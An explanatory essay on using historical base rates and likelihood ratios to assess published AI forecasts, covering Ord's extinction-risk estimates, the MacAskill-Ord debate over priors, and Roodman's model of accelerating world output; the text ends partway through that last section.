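# Published AI forecasts that start from a historical base rate and adjust it for specific evidence

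## Base rates, evidence and the arithmetic of updating

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Doctors use a base rate when they consider how common a disease is before interpreting a test for it. Forecasters similarly start from the historical frequency, then adjust it up or down based on evidence specific to the case.

Since 2019, a number of researchers have published AI forecasts that start from a historical base rate and adjust it for specific evidence. Some estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction start from natural extinction rates. Some forecasts of explosive economic growth start from the history of world output, and some forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human) start from the record of other ambitious technologies. Because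 each author states the starting point, a reader can use a little probability theory to measure the adjustment and then judge whether the evidence was strong enough to justify it.

### Reference classes and the outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of work, he asked each member to write down how long the team would take to finish a draft. The answers centred on two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took another eight years.

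Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the team's own estimate, based on its plan and progress so far, the inside view. The outside view is a forecast from comparable past cases that ignores the details of the case at hand. Kahneman argues that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and may show that the inside view is nowhere near it. He calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and does not offer it as proof of the method. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (1993) adds that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and so forecast too optimistically from plans and scenarios. The term "outside view" is now also used more loosely, as LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* notes, but only the narrow sense, an estimate from similar past cases, yields a base rate.

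Kahneman treats the base rate as an anchor to adjust from. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, your best guess at her height is the city's average for women. If you then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, you guess higher.

The starting base rate depends on the reference class, and any case belongs to many classes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives mortality rates as an example. Of the roughly 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died during the year, a rate of 0.87%. Among the 16.6 million who were 75 or older, the rate was 8.2%. Two forecasters estimating an 80-year-old American's risk of death could therefore start almost a factor of ten apart. The narrower class is better here because it still contains millions of people. For AI, narrow classes contain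 almost no cases and broad ones contain things that resemble AI only loosely. Much of the disagreement between forecasters is about which of these loose comparisons to accept.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The prior is the probability a person assigns to an event before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. A base rate often serves as the prior. Calculating the posterior from the prior is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

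The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem, in its odds form, is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 past technologies at some early stage reached the market within ten years, a base rate of 2%. Half of those 20 had produced a striking public demonstration by that stage, compared with a tenth of the other 980. A demonstration is five times as common among the successes, so its likelihood ratio is 5. If a new technology at the same stage produces one, its prior odds of 2/98, or 0.0204, are multiplied by 5 to give 0.102, which is a probability of about 9%. Counting the technologies directly gives the same answer, since 10 successes and 98 failures had demonstrations and 10 out of 108 is 9.3%.

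Multiplying the probability itself by 5 is roughly right only when the prior is small. Here it would have given 10%, which is close to the correct answer, but it turns a prior of 30% into 150%, whereas the odds rule gives 68%.

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the prior unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. Vivid evidence can still have a ratio near 1. If about half of the failed technologies had produced striking demonstrations, as half of the successful ones did, a new demonstration would barely change the forecast.

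In the mortality figures, narrowing the reference class to people 75 or older gives the same probability as starting with all Americans and updating on age. About 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, against 5.6% of those who survived the year, so being that old has a likelihood ratio of about 10. Applying that ratio to the base rate of 0.87% gives 8.2%, exactly the rate in the narrower class. A forecaster who starts from 8.2% and then adjusts upward for age has therefore counted age twice.

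### From a yearly rate to a probability over a period

Many base rates are yearly, while forecasts usually concern a date or a span of decades. The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. The chance that the event happens within several years is one minus the chance that it happens in none of them. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of two years without the event is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance of sixteen years without it is 0.99 to the sixteenth power, or about 0.85. The chance that it happens at some point in the sixteen years is therefore about 15%.

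Pierre-Simon Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902) includes the general principle that the chance of an event occurring a given number of times in a row, in the same circumstances, is its single chance raised to that power. Adding a 1% annual chance sixteen times gives 16%, which is only slightly too high, but adding it over a century gives 100% when the true figure is 63%. If the annual chance varies, the forecaster multiplies the chances of getting through each year without the event. The conversion also works in reverse, so a 20% chance over fifty years corresponds to a constant annual chance of about 0.45%.

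### When the event has never happened

For human extinction or the arrival of AGI, the record contains no cases at all, and dividing zero by the number of years gives a hazard rate of zero. Nobody should accept that after a short record, just as three sunrises would not make a fourth certain. Laplace's rule of succession is the standard repair. After a number of trials, some of them successes, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

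(successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

The formula follows from assuming, before any trial, that the unknown chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Laplace illustrated it with the sunrise. He took recorded history as five thousand years, or about 1.8 million days, with a sunrise on every one, and put the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. His example therefore combines a count of past cases with an adjustment for what the count leaves out.

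For an event that has not happened in N years, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(N + 2) for the next year, which is 1 in 12 after ten years and 1 in 52 after fifty. The chance falls because each year without the event is evidence that its yearly chance is low. Suppose a problem is either hard, with a 1% chance of solution each year, or easy, with a 10% chance, and both seem equally likely at first. The chance of a solution in the first year is then 5.5%. The probability of going twenty years without a solution is 82% if the problem is hard and 12% if it is easy, a likelihood ratio of nearly 7 in favour of hard. After those twenty years, the probability that the problem is hard has risen from 50% to 87%, and the chance of a solution in the next year has dropped to about 2.2%.

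Under Laplace's rule, each further year of failure lowers the estimated annual chance of success, so a forecast covering several years has to account for the decline. After fifty years of failure, the rule gives a 1 in 52 chance of success in the next year. Holding that rate steady for sixteen years would give a 27% chance of success. With the rate falling after each failure, the chance of no success is 51/52 × 52/53 × ... × 66/67, which simplifies to 51/67, so the chance of success is 24%.

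One weakness of Laplace's rule of succession for forecasting AI is that it gives a 50% chance of success in the first trial, before there is any record. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson started from the rule to forecast AGI but replaced the 50% with a much lower figure for this reason. In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, he points out that the rule would have given the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. The error shrinks as the record grows, but it lasts a long time when the true rate is very low.

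The rule's other weakness is that its answer depends on what counts as a trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a seismologist and her assistant in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. The seismologist treats the decade as one trial and finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Her assistant treats it as ten yearly trials and finds 11/21, or 52%. Sevilla and Erdil remove this dependence by letting the trials become infinitely short. If nothing has happened in T years, the probability that nothing happens in the next t years becomes 1/(1 + t/T), which gives a 50% chance of another quiet decade whatever the unit of time. They warn that this version shares the original rule's other weakness and will still overestimate the chance of an event when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

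### The implied likelihood ratio

Forecasters usually publish probabilities and seldom likelihood ratios. If they publish both a prior and a posterior, a reader can calculate the implied likelihood ratio by dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds. In an example from LessWrong's *Odds technical explanation*, a probability rises from 1/3 to 4/5, so the odds go from 1:2 to 4:1 and the implied likelihood ratio is 8.

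The following pairs are invented.

| Prior | Posterior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58% | 0.667 | 1.381 | 2.1 |
| 2% | 20% | 0.0204 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.0010 | 0.111 | 111 |
| 50% | 20% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The top two rows both show a rise of 18 percentage points, but the second requires evidence about six times as strong. The third shows a rise of only 10 points but requires far stronger evidence than either. When the starting probability is small, as it is in most work on extinction, the rise in percentage points is a poor guide to how strong the evidence must be.

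A reader can also check an implied likelihood ratio without any model of AI. The probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 12 requires that the evidence had a probability of at most about 8% if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 111 requires less than 1%. The reader can then judge whether the evidence the forecaster cites, such as a run of benchmark results or a survey of experts, would be that unlikely in a world where the forecast event never happens.

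This is a variation on an older method, which *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1950, Good considered a person guessing random digits as a test of extrasensory perception. Twenty correct guesses in a row have a likelihood ratio of 10 to the twentieth power, so they should persuade anyone whose prior odds were better than one in 10 to the twentieth power. Three correct guesses have a ratio of only 1,000, so a sceptic with prior odds below one in a thousand can still think the power less likely than not. Good took the evidence as given, solved for the prior, and asked whether anyone could reasonably defend it. A published forecast gives the prior and the posterior, so the unknown is the strength of the evidence.

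Some statisticians object that working backwards lets people choose whatever prior produces the answer they want. A forecaster could similarly settle on a final number by feel and then find a base rate to put in front of it. Good held that Bayes' theorem only constrains which numbers are consistent with each other, and that the order in which a person arrives at them makes no difference. On that view, a forecaster who publishes a base rate and a final forecast is committed to the ratio they imply and can fairly be asked to defend it, even if they didn't use it to reach the forecast.

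The two numbers must describe the same event over the same period. Suppose a forecaster cites a historical rate of 1% a year and concludes that the chance over the next sixteen years is 30%. Comparing 1% with 30% directly gives an implied ratio of 42. Converting the yearly rate to a sixteen-year probability first gives a prior of 15% and a ratio of about 2.5. Forecasts of dates need a similar step. When someone moves a median arrival year a decade earlier, the reader has to pick a year and find the probability of arrival by then in the old and new forecasts before comparing odds. If that probability rose from 10% to 25%, the implied ratio is 3.

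None of this works on a forecast with no stated prior. A bare 10% is compatible with a base rate of 1% and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, with a base rate of 10% and uninformative evidence, or with a base rate of 30% and evidence against the event. The forecaster may have good reasons, and if the event has a date attached, the forecast can be checked against the outcome once that date passes. Until then, a critic can't tell whether they disagree with the base rate or with the reading of the evidence.

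## From natural extinction rates to a one-in-ten estimate of AI risk, 2019 to 2020

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, will end humanity or ruin its future this century. His estimate for AI was 1 in 10. The natural figure rests on a historical record, and Ord had helped work out in 2019 what that record implies. The natural figure can serve as a base rate for the AI forecast only if the record covers the kind of risk that AI poses.

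### A bound from 200,000 years of survival

Because *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct, its extinction rate can't be calculated by counting past extinctions. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead bounded the rate using how long humans have survived, which reflects every natural hazard. Adding up the risks from known hazards could miss those that nobody has discovered.

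They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate, μ, an assumption that fits the fossil record of many groups of species. The probability of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species has about 2 chances in a billion of lasting 200,000 years. Humans have lasted that long, so the rate is almost certainly lower.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall bounded the yearly chance of natural extinction by comparing candidate rates with a baseline of 1 in 100 million, at which humanity would almost certainly survive 200,000 years. Surviving that long is a tenth as probable at a rate of 1 in 87,000 as at the baseline, and a millionth as probable at 1 in 14,000. They concluded that the yearly chance is below 1 in 87,000 with modest confidence and below 1 in 14,000 with near certainty.

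| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly bound, modest confidence | Yearly bound, near certainty | Modest bound per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 870 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 1,370 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 2,550 |
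| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

The choice of reference class changes the bound by a factor of ten, as it did with the American death rates. A longer record gives a tighter bound, but using it means assuming that a species like *Homo erectus* is a fair stand-in for modern humans.

These figures are all upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower. Assigning probabilities to the rate itself would require a prior over possible rates, which the paper doesn't supply. The choice of prior hardly matters for the highest rates, though. For example, someone who initially thought a rate of 1 in 14,000 was a thousand times more likely than the baseline would think it a thousand times less likely after seeing the record.

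Other evidence also suggests that the natural extinction rate is low. The highest estimate cited for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well under the bound of 1 in 87,000 a year. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen more often than the bound, every 17,000 years by one estimate, but they are evidently not enough to cause extinction. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

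### Observer selection

The survival record may be misleading, because only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can date its own fossils. Even if most human-like species die out early, the survivors will find a long, unbroken history and may wrongly conclude that they were never in much danger.

To measure the bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that early humans had to pass a further step, such as acquiring language or writing, before they could study their own past. They modelled this step in four ways: as a chance event with a constant rate, a chance event that becomes more likely over time, a sequence of several chance events, and an event that occurs after a fixed period.

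With a constant rate, the bias is small. Even if the expected wait for science is vastly longer than 200,000 years, the bound of 1 in 87,000 loosens only to about 1 in 53,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. This is because when extinction usually comes quickly, the few lineages that acquire science must do so quickly too. If extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science would take a million years on average, the lineages that acquire it will have taken about 1,000 years, and their scientists will see a short record. Scientists who see a record of 200,000 years can therefore still rule out high extinction rates.

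This reasoning fails if science can't develop early. If science always takes 195,000 years to develop, every observer will find that their species has survived at least that long, so those years are no evidence about the extinction rate. Only the last 5,000 years are evidence, and a species facing a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk has a 61% chance of surviving them. The models with several steps or a rising rate approach this result if their parameters make early science nearly impossible. For example, a 16-step model can make a 200,000-year survival record unsurprising at a yearly extinction rate of 1 in 14,000, but only if science has less than a 0.02% chance of developing within 100,000 years.

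Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall think that confidence of this kind is unrealistic. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, while modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so development in one place could evidently run more than 100,000 years ahead of another. This is indirect evidence, because making art is very different from dating fossils, and nobody knows how early science could have arrived. The figures for other species are a better safeguard, since the survival of mammals millions of years ago has little bearing on whether anyone is here to study them.

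In a podcast interview about the book, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, co-host Arden Koehler objected that humans with a much shorter history would not have become clever enough to ask the question. Ord agreed that this complicates matters. He said that he makes no active use of anthropics (the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence), but that some theories of it, if true, would challenge some of the book's claims.

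### The estimates in *The Precipice*

Ord's book estimates the risk of "existential catastrophe" over the next hundred years. He uses the term to mean human extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. He puts the risk at 1 in a million from asteroids and comets, 1 in 10,000 from supervolcanoes, and 1 in a billion from exploding stars. He gives 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with human interests. His total for all risks is 1 in 6.

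AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) gives Ord's total for natural risks as 1 in 10,000, and several lines of evidence support it. Ord counts 2,000 centuries of human survival, from which Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 of extinction in the next century. He treats this as an upper limit because people now live on many continents and grow many crops. The hominin lifespans imply a risk between about 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 14,000 per century if the extinction rate is constant. The individual natural hazards also add up to 1 in 10,000, nearly all from supervolcanoes. Ord excludes natural pandemics from this total because travel and trade may have made them more dangerous than they were for most of human history.

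The AI figure comes from a different kind of calculation. Ord told 80,000 Hours that it can be seen as a product of two judgements:

chance of AI more intelligent than humanity this century (50%) × chance that humanity then loses control of its future (20%) = 10%.

For the 50%, Ord cited the typical view of AI experts, a survey of the public that gave about the same answer, and his own knowledge of the field. He thought anyone with a wildly different number should have to explain why. For the 20%, he argued that humans, unlike blackbirds and orangutans, control their own future because of their intelligence and their ability to communicate and cooperate. A more intelligent system would remove that advantage. The researchers trying to give AI systems human values find the work extremely difficult and are not very hopeful, so Ord saw little reason to put the chance of a good outcome above 80%.

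Ord's 1 in 10 is a rough figure. The estimates in *The Precipice* are meant "to show the right order of magnitude", as quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. In the interview he said that an estimate of 2% for AI would not be very different from his own, because in such an uncertain area it takes little evidence to move someone by a factor of five. His estimates also assume that people will respond to the danger. If the world carried on mostly ignoring these risks, he would put the total risk at about 1 in 3.

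### Whether 1 in 10 is an adjusted base rate

The survival record can't serve as a prior for the risk from AI. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall limit their bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, and they name artificial general intelligence among the possible dangers from future technology. Suppose that AI either is harmless or will end human control of the future within a century. Humans had the same chance of surviving the past 200,000 years in both cases, because there was no AI. The likelihood ratio in the odds form of Bayes' theorem is therefore 1, so a forecaster's odds should stay the same after considering the record.

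Ord said that a person begins with some impression of how likely each danger is to destroy humanity. Learning that humans have survived for 2,000 centuries lowers the estimates for asteroids and other natural hazards, but nothing comparable lowers the estimates for dangers that humans create. He added that this lack of reassurance does not show those risks to be high, and that a high estimate needs separate arguments. His figures for natural hazards and AI therefore cover different causes, and he adds them together in his total. The ratio of their odds, about 1,100, does not measure the strength of any evidence. Had the natural figure been 1 in a million, his estimate for AI would still have been 1 in 10.

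The survival record also covers a different event. It counts extinctions, whereas Ord told the interviewers that he was not claiming AI would kill everyone. An AI that kept humans alive but took control of their future would count as an existential catastrophe in his sense. The record of civilisation lasting without a permanent collapse is much shorter. Ord reckoned that the roughly 50 centuries since the first cities and writing would give a 2% risk for the next century, and that counting from the industrial revolution would give 50%. He concluded that such short records put only a weak limit on the risk. The adjustment to 10% looks huge largely because it starts from the natural extinction rate, since modest evidence would be enough to raise an estimate from 2% to 10%.

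Some forecasts about new dangers adjust a natural rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider the claim that a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. Because disease is an old hazard, humanity's survival record applies, and the claim implies that modern conditions have made disease between 14 and 870 times more dangerous, depending on which bound is used. A critic can ask whether air travel and crowded cities could plausibly have done that. The same comparison isn't possible for AI, which has no earlier, natural version.

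For nuclear war, the paper uses the same kind of calculation that Ord later used for AI. It takes John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even", and supposes that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction. Multiplying the two gives an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the near-certain upper bound on natural risk. Both inputs are judgements, and the natural rate is used only for comparison.

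Even so, past survival is some evidence about new risks. Koehler and Ord agreed that if humans survived past disasters because they are resilient, and not merely because few disasters happened, other dangers should look slightly less threatening. Ord gave the example of the glacial and interglacial periods that humans survived. He did not put a number on the effect, and it is hard to see how resilience to cold would help much against an adversary more intelligent than humans.

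The step from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 is thus a change of reference class, and the new class contains no historical cases. Ord described his 50% as in line with "all of the relevant outside views", but he used the term loosely to mean the opinions of experts and the public. He cites no survey for the 20%. A forecaster who wanted an outside view in Kahneman's sense would need cases of one intelligent group encountering a more capable one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention a possible example in passing, that *Homo sapiens* probably drove some other hominin species to extinction, but neither they nor Ord derive a rate from it.

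### MacAskill and Ord on the choice of prior

Before the book appeared, Ord had debated whether any claim that the present century is exceptional should start from a tiny prior. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, argued that it should. William MacAskill is a philosopher who, like Ord, helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. He called a time influential if someone who cares about the very long-run future would want to give people living then extra resources to spend directly.

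His prior treats every century as equally likely to be the most influential one. He assumed a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years, which gives an expected future of at least a million centuries and a prior of 1 in a million for this one. To allow for the greater importance of early centuries, he considered only the first tenth of history, which raised the prior to 1 in 100,000. Raising that to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. He put the ratio for a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 at around 3, and noted that statisticians regard 100 as decisive.

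MacAskill argued that the evidence for an exceptional century consists of informal arguments about the future and can't be anywhere near that strong. He supposed that people at the most influential time would certainly see signs of it, and that people at other times might see equally convincing signs about 1% of the time. That would be the rate if one century in the past 10,000 years had seemed so momentous to those living in it. He thought 1% was conservative, given the rise of the world religions, the Reformation and the two world wars. The likelihood ratio is then at most 100, which raises the probability only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. After weighing other considerations, he put the probability between 0.1% and 1%, though he called this estimate made-up and unstable.

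He also thought that a person who concludes that they live at the most important time in history has probably made a mistake, because faulty reasoning is much more common than such times. Similarly, if someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it.

In the comments under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Ord accepted that the evidence could not overcome a prior of 1 in 100,000, but he objected to the prior. Extinction, or an event that permanently fixes humanity's values, can happen only once, so the probability that it happens in a given century should fall over time. Laplace's rule gives a prior that declines this way. After 2,000 centuries without such an event, it puts the chance of one in the next century at about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred a variant that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, which produces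 about 1 in 4,000.

He then measured time in lifetimes instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so on this measure the coming century is about a twentieth of history so far. This raises the prior to 5%, or 2.5% with his preferred variant, and getting to 10% then takes a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4 instead of 10,000. Even someone who gives Ord's prior only a 10% chance of being right, and MacAskill's a 90% chance, gets a combined prior of 0.5%, which takes a ratio of about 22 to reach 10%.

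MacAskill replied that Ord was assigning a prior to the claim that a pivotal event will happen this century, while he was assigning one to the claim that this is the most influential time. He argued that Laplace's rule gives absurd answers for claims about the most extreme case. The first person would have a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if billions followed. In a world of exactly three people, the three probabilities would add up to 75%, though one of them must be the strongest. The answer also depends on whether the count begins with the information age, the industrial revolution or the origin of mammals.

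Ord agreed that he would not use the rule for a quality like strength when the total population is known. He restricted it to events that block their own recurrence and to cases where nobody knows how long the series will be. He also backed away from the precise version of his prior, saying it illustrated a weaker claim that the prior should decline, and that MacAskill therefore could not get his extreme result from the prior alone. His main objection to the uniform prior was that it seems to imply that extinction in the next century is almost impossible, even after looking at the evidence.

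In a March 2020 edit, MacAskill restated his prior as 1 in n if civilisation lasts for n centuries, with a separate judgement about how large n is likely to be. This answers Ord's objection, because a high risk of extinction soon makes a small n more likely. It also narrows MacAskill's argument, which now counts against combining a high risk now with an enormous future if humanity survives, as *The Precipice* does, but not against a 1 in 10 risk from AI by itself.

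For estimating whether a catastrophe will happen this century, a declining prior is the better choice, because the event can happen only once. Ord's 5% is harder to accept. It comes from counting time in human lifetimes, which suits events that people cause, since more people means more chances to cause them. But asteroids don't arrive faster when the population grows. Applied to natural extinction, the same count would give 5% a century, about seven times the near-certain upper bound that Ord had published that summer. The 5% also covers any pivotal event, good or bad, and isn't specific to AI. A third commenter noted that past data fit neither prior well. Under a uniform prior, it is astonishing that agriculture led to the modern world so early in human history, while under the kind Ord favoured, it is surprising that such events took so long.

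MacAskill later developed his case in a paper, which the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* divides into a base-rate argument and an inductive argument. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* criticises the paper for giving no actual numbers for its prior and posterior, so the size of the adjustment cannot be checked. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticised both arguments and found unresolved ambiguities in MacAskill's definition of influence.

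### Criticism and Ord's reassessment

*Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (Fodor, 2020) makes the most direct criticism of Ord's 1 in 10 estimate, arguing that the evidence does not support a number that high. It argues that neither engineered pandemics nor AI poses nearly as high a risk as Ord claims, and that without those two risks the present century is not exceptionally dangerous. James Fodor also proposed using past predictions of the end of the world as a reference class. People have made such predictions for a very long time and have a poor record, so he argued that a new one deserves scepticism until there is good evidence for it.

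The class of past doomsday predictions has a selection problem like the one in the survival record, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. The problem is smaller for predictions that civilisation would end, which survivors could have confirmed. The class is better evidence about forecasters than about AI. It suggests that people who feel sure a catastrophe is coming are usually wrong, which is a good reason to distrust a confident forecast, but Ord's 1 in 10 is not a prediction that the catastrophe will happen.

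Ord told 80,000 Hours that scientists often start with a tiny probability and require the other side to prove it should be higher. He thought this might help prevent false positives in science but was not how a rational person forms beliefs. He saw no reason to start near zero if experts give a 50% chance to AI that outstrips humans and nobody knows whether humans would stay in control. He would put the chance of losing control between 5% and 95%.

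This answer addresses the case for a prior of nearly zero, but it gives little reason to prefer 20% to 5%. Koehler observed that Ord's estimates rise as the danger becomes less precedented. Ord agreed that the two were strongly connected, because precedents allow people to confirm that a rate is low. He also accepted that a small amount of new evidence could change the estimates for unprecedented risks the most. Such an estimate reflects a lack of evidence that the risk is low as much as positive evidence that it is high, and new evidence should affect it more than it affects the estimate for asteroids.

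Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024) reviewed that evidence but gave no new probabilities. He said his figures were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten and none had moved very far. He judged climate risk lower, nuclear risk higher, and the picture for AI mixed. When he wrote the book, the leading AI systems were game-playing agents with no knowledge of human values. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong and are not inherently agents, which he considered a big change from the book's scenario. But the largest technology companies had begun racing each other, while government interest in regulation had grown sharply.

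A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The Precipice Revisited* replied that companies were already trying to build agents, and cited the ability of Anthropic's Claude to operate a computer. Another reader asked whether Ord had also reconsidered the models behind his original numbers, and recommended a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad as the best. The talk does not address that question; it reviews developments since 2019 without revising the original product of 50% and 20%. *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, an interview The Generalist published some time after the book, still gives his estimate of overall risk as roughly one in six.

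One of the two numbers behind the AI estimate seems to have risen since 2020. In a July 2026 interview, summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026), Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the pace of scientific progress. His 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a century. If the remaining 20% is split evenly between the two ends, this implies a chance of nearly 90% that such AI arrives within a hundred years. In 2020 he gave a 50% chance for AI more intelligent than humanity, so the comparison is rough. If the 20% chance of losing control is unchanged, multiplying the two numbers now gives about 18%.

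That 18% is a calculation from Ord's numbers, and it would be wrong if his estimate of the chance of losing control has also changed since 2020. Even if it is right, the change from 10% is small given how heavily he rounds his numbers.

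## The history of world output as a prior for AI-driven explosive growth

Economic growth, unlike human extinction or the arrival of AGI, has a long record of past values, but that record supports two very different base rates. For about 150 years, income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by roughly 2% a year, and forecasters who start from that experience expect the world economy to keep growing by 2 to 3%. Over the past 10,000 years, however, growth has sped up. As Davidson notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), annual growth in gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) did not pass 0.03% until 5000 BCE. It passed ten times that rate, 0.3%, in 1400, and went above 3% early in the twentieth century.

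The first of these tenfold rises in world output took more than 6,000 years and the next about 500. Someone who extends the pattern would expect growth of 30% a year within a few decades. At that rate output doubles in less than three years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%.

### Why accelerating growth reaches infinity

The simplest model of accelerating growth makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

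growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is output, s is a constant that scales the growth rate, and B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with output. If B is zero, the economy grows at a constant percentage rate. If B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Suppose an economy grows by 1% a year and B equals 1, so its growth rate doubles whenever its size does. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. However many doublings follow, the total stays under 100 years, so the economy passes every finite size before year 100. For any positive B, the number of years until output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. With 3% growth and a B of 0.5, that is about 67 years. The economist Robert Solow noted that passing any bound by a set date is very different from passing it eventually.

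AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the growth rate has risen roughly in line with the size of the world economy, which corresponds to a B of 1. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population in 1960. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

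Economists have an explanation for why an economy might grow faster as it gets larger. Only one person can use a plough at a time, but any number of people can use the idea of a plough. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) gives an example that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. If people reinvest enough to double everything except technology, output doubles, because they have in effect built a second copy of the economy. If they also double technology, output quadruples. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input triples and output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth speeds up because a larger economy can pay for more ideas, and each idea can be used throughout the economy.

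### Roodman's fit to 12,000 years of data

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), set out to estimate a base rate for changes in growth from the whole historical record of world output. He called this the outside view, in Kahneman and Tversky's sense. He treated the usual forecast of 2.5% growth a year or less as the inside view, since it relies on details such as slowing population growth and the limits of catching up with richer countries.

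Roodman's preferred series runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion. The premodern population figures come mostly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The income figures come mostly from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who gives world estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and more frequent ones after that. Roodman filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose in proportion to population on a logarithmic scale.

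Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through such data. Roodman added a random shock at every instant, using mathematics that economists developed to price stock options. Each shock changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth. In one of 20 simulated histories, output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still has not exploded by 5000 CE. Most of the real data points lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories.

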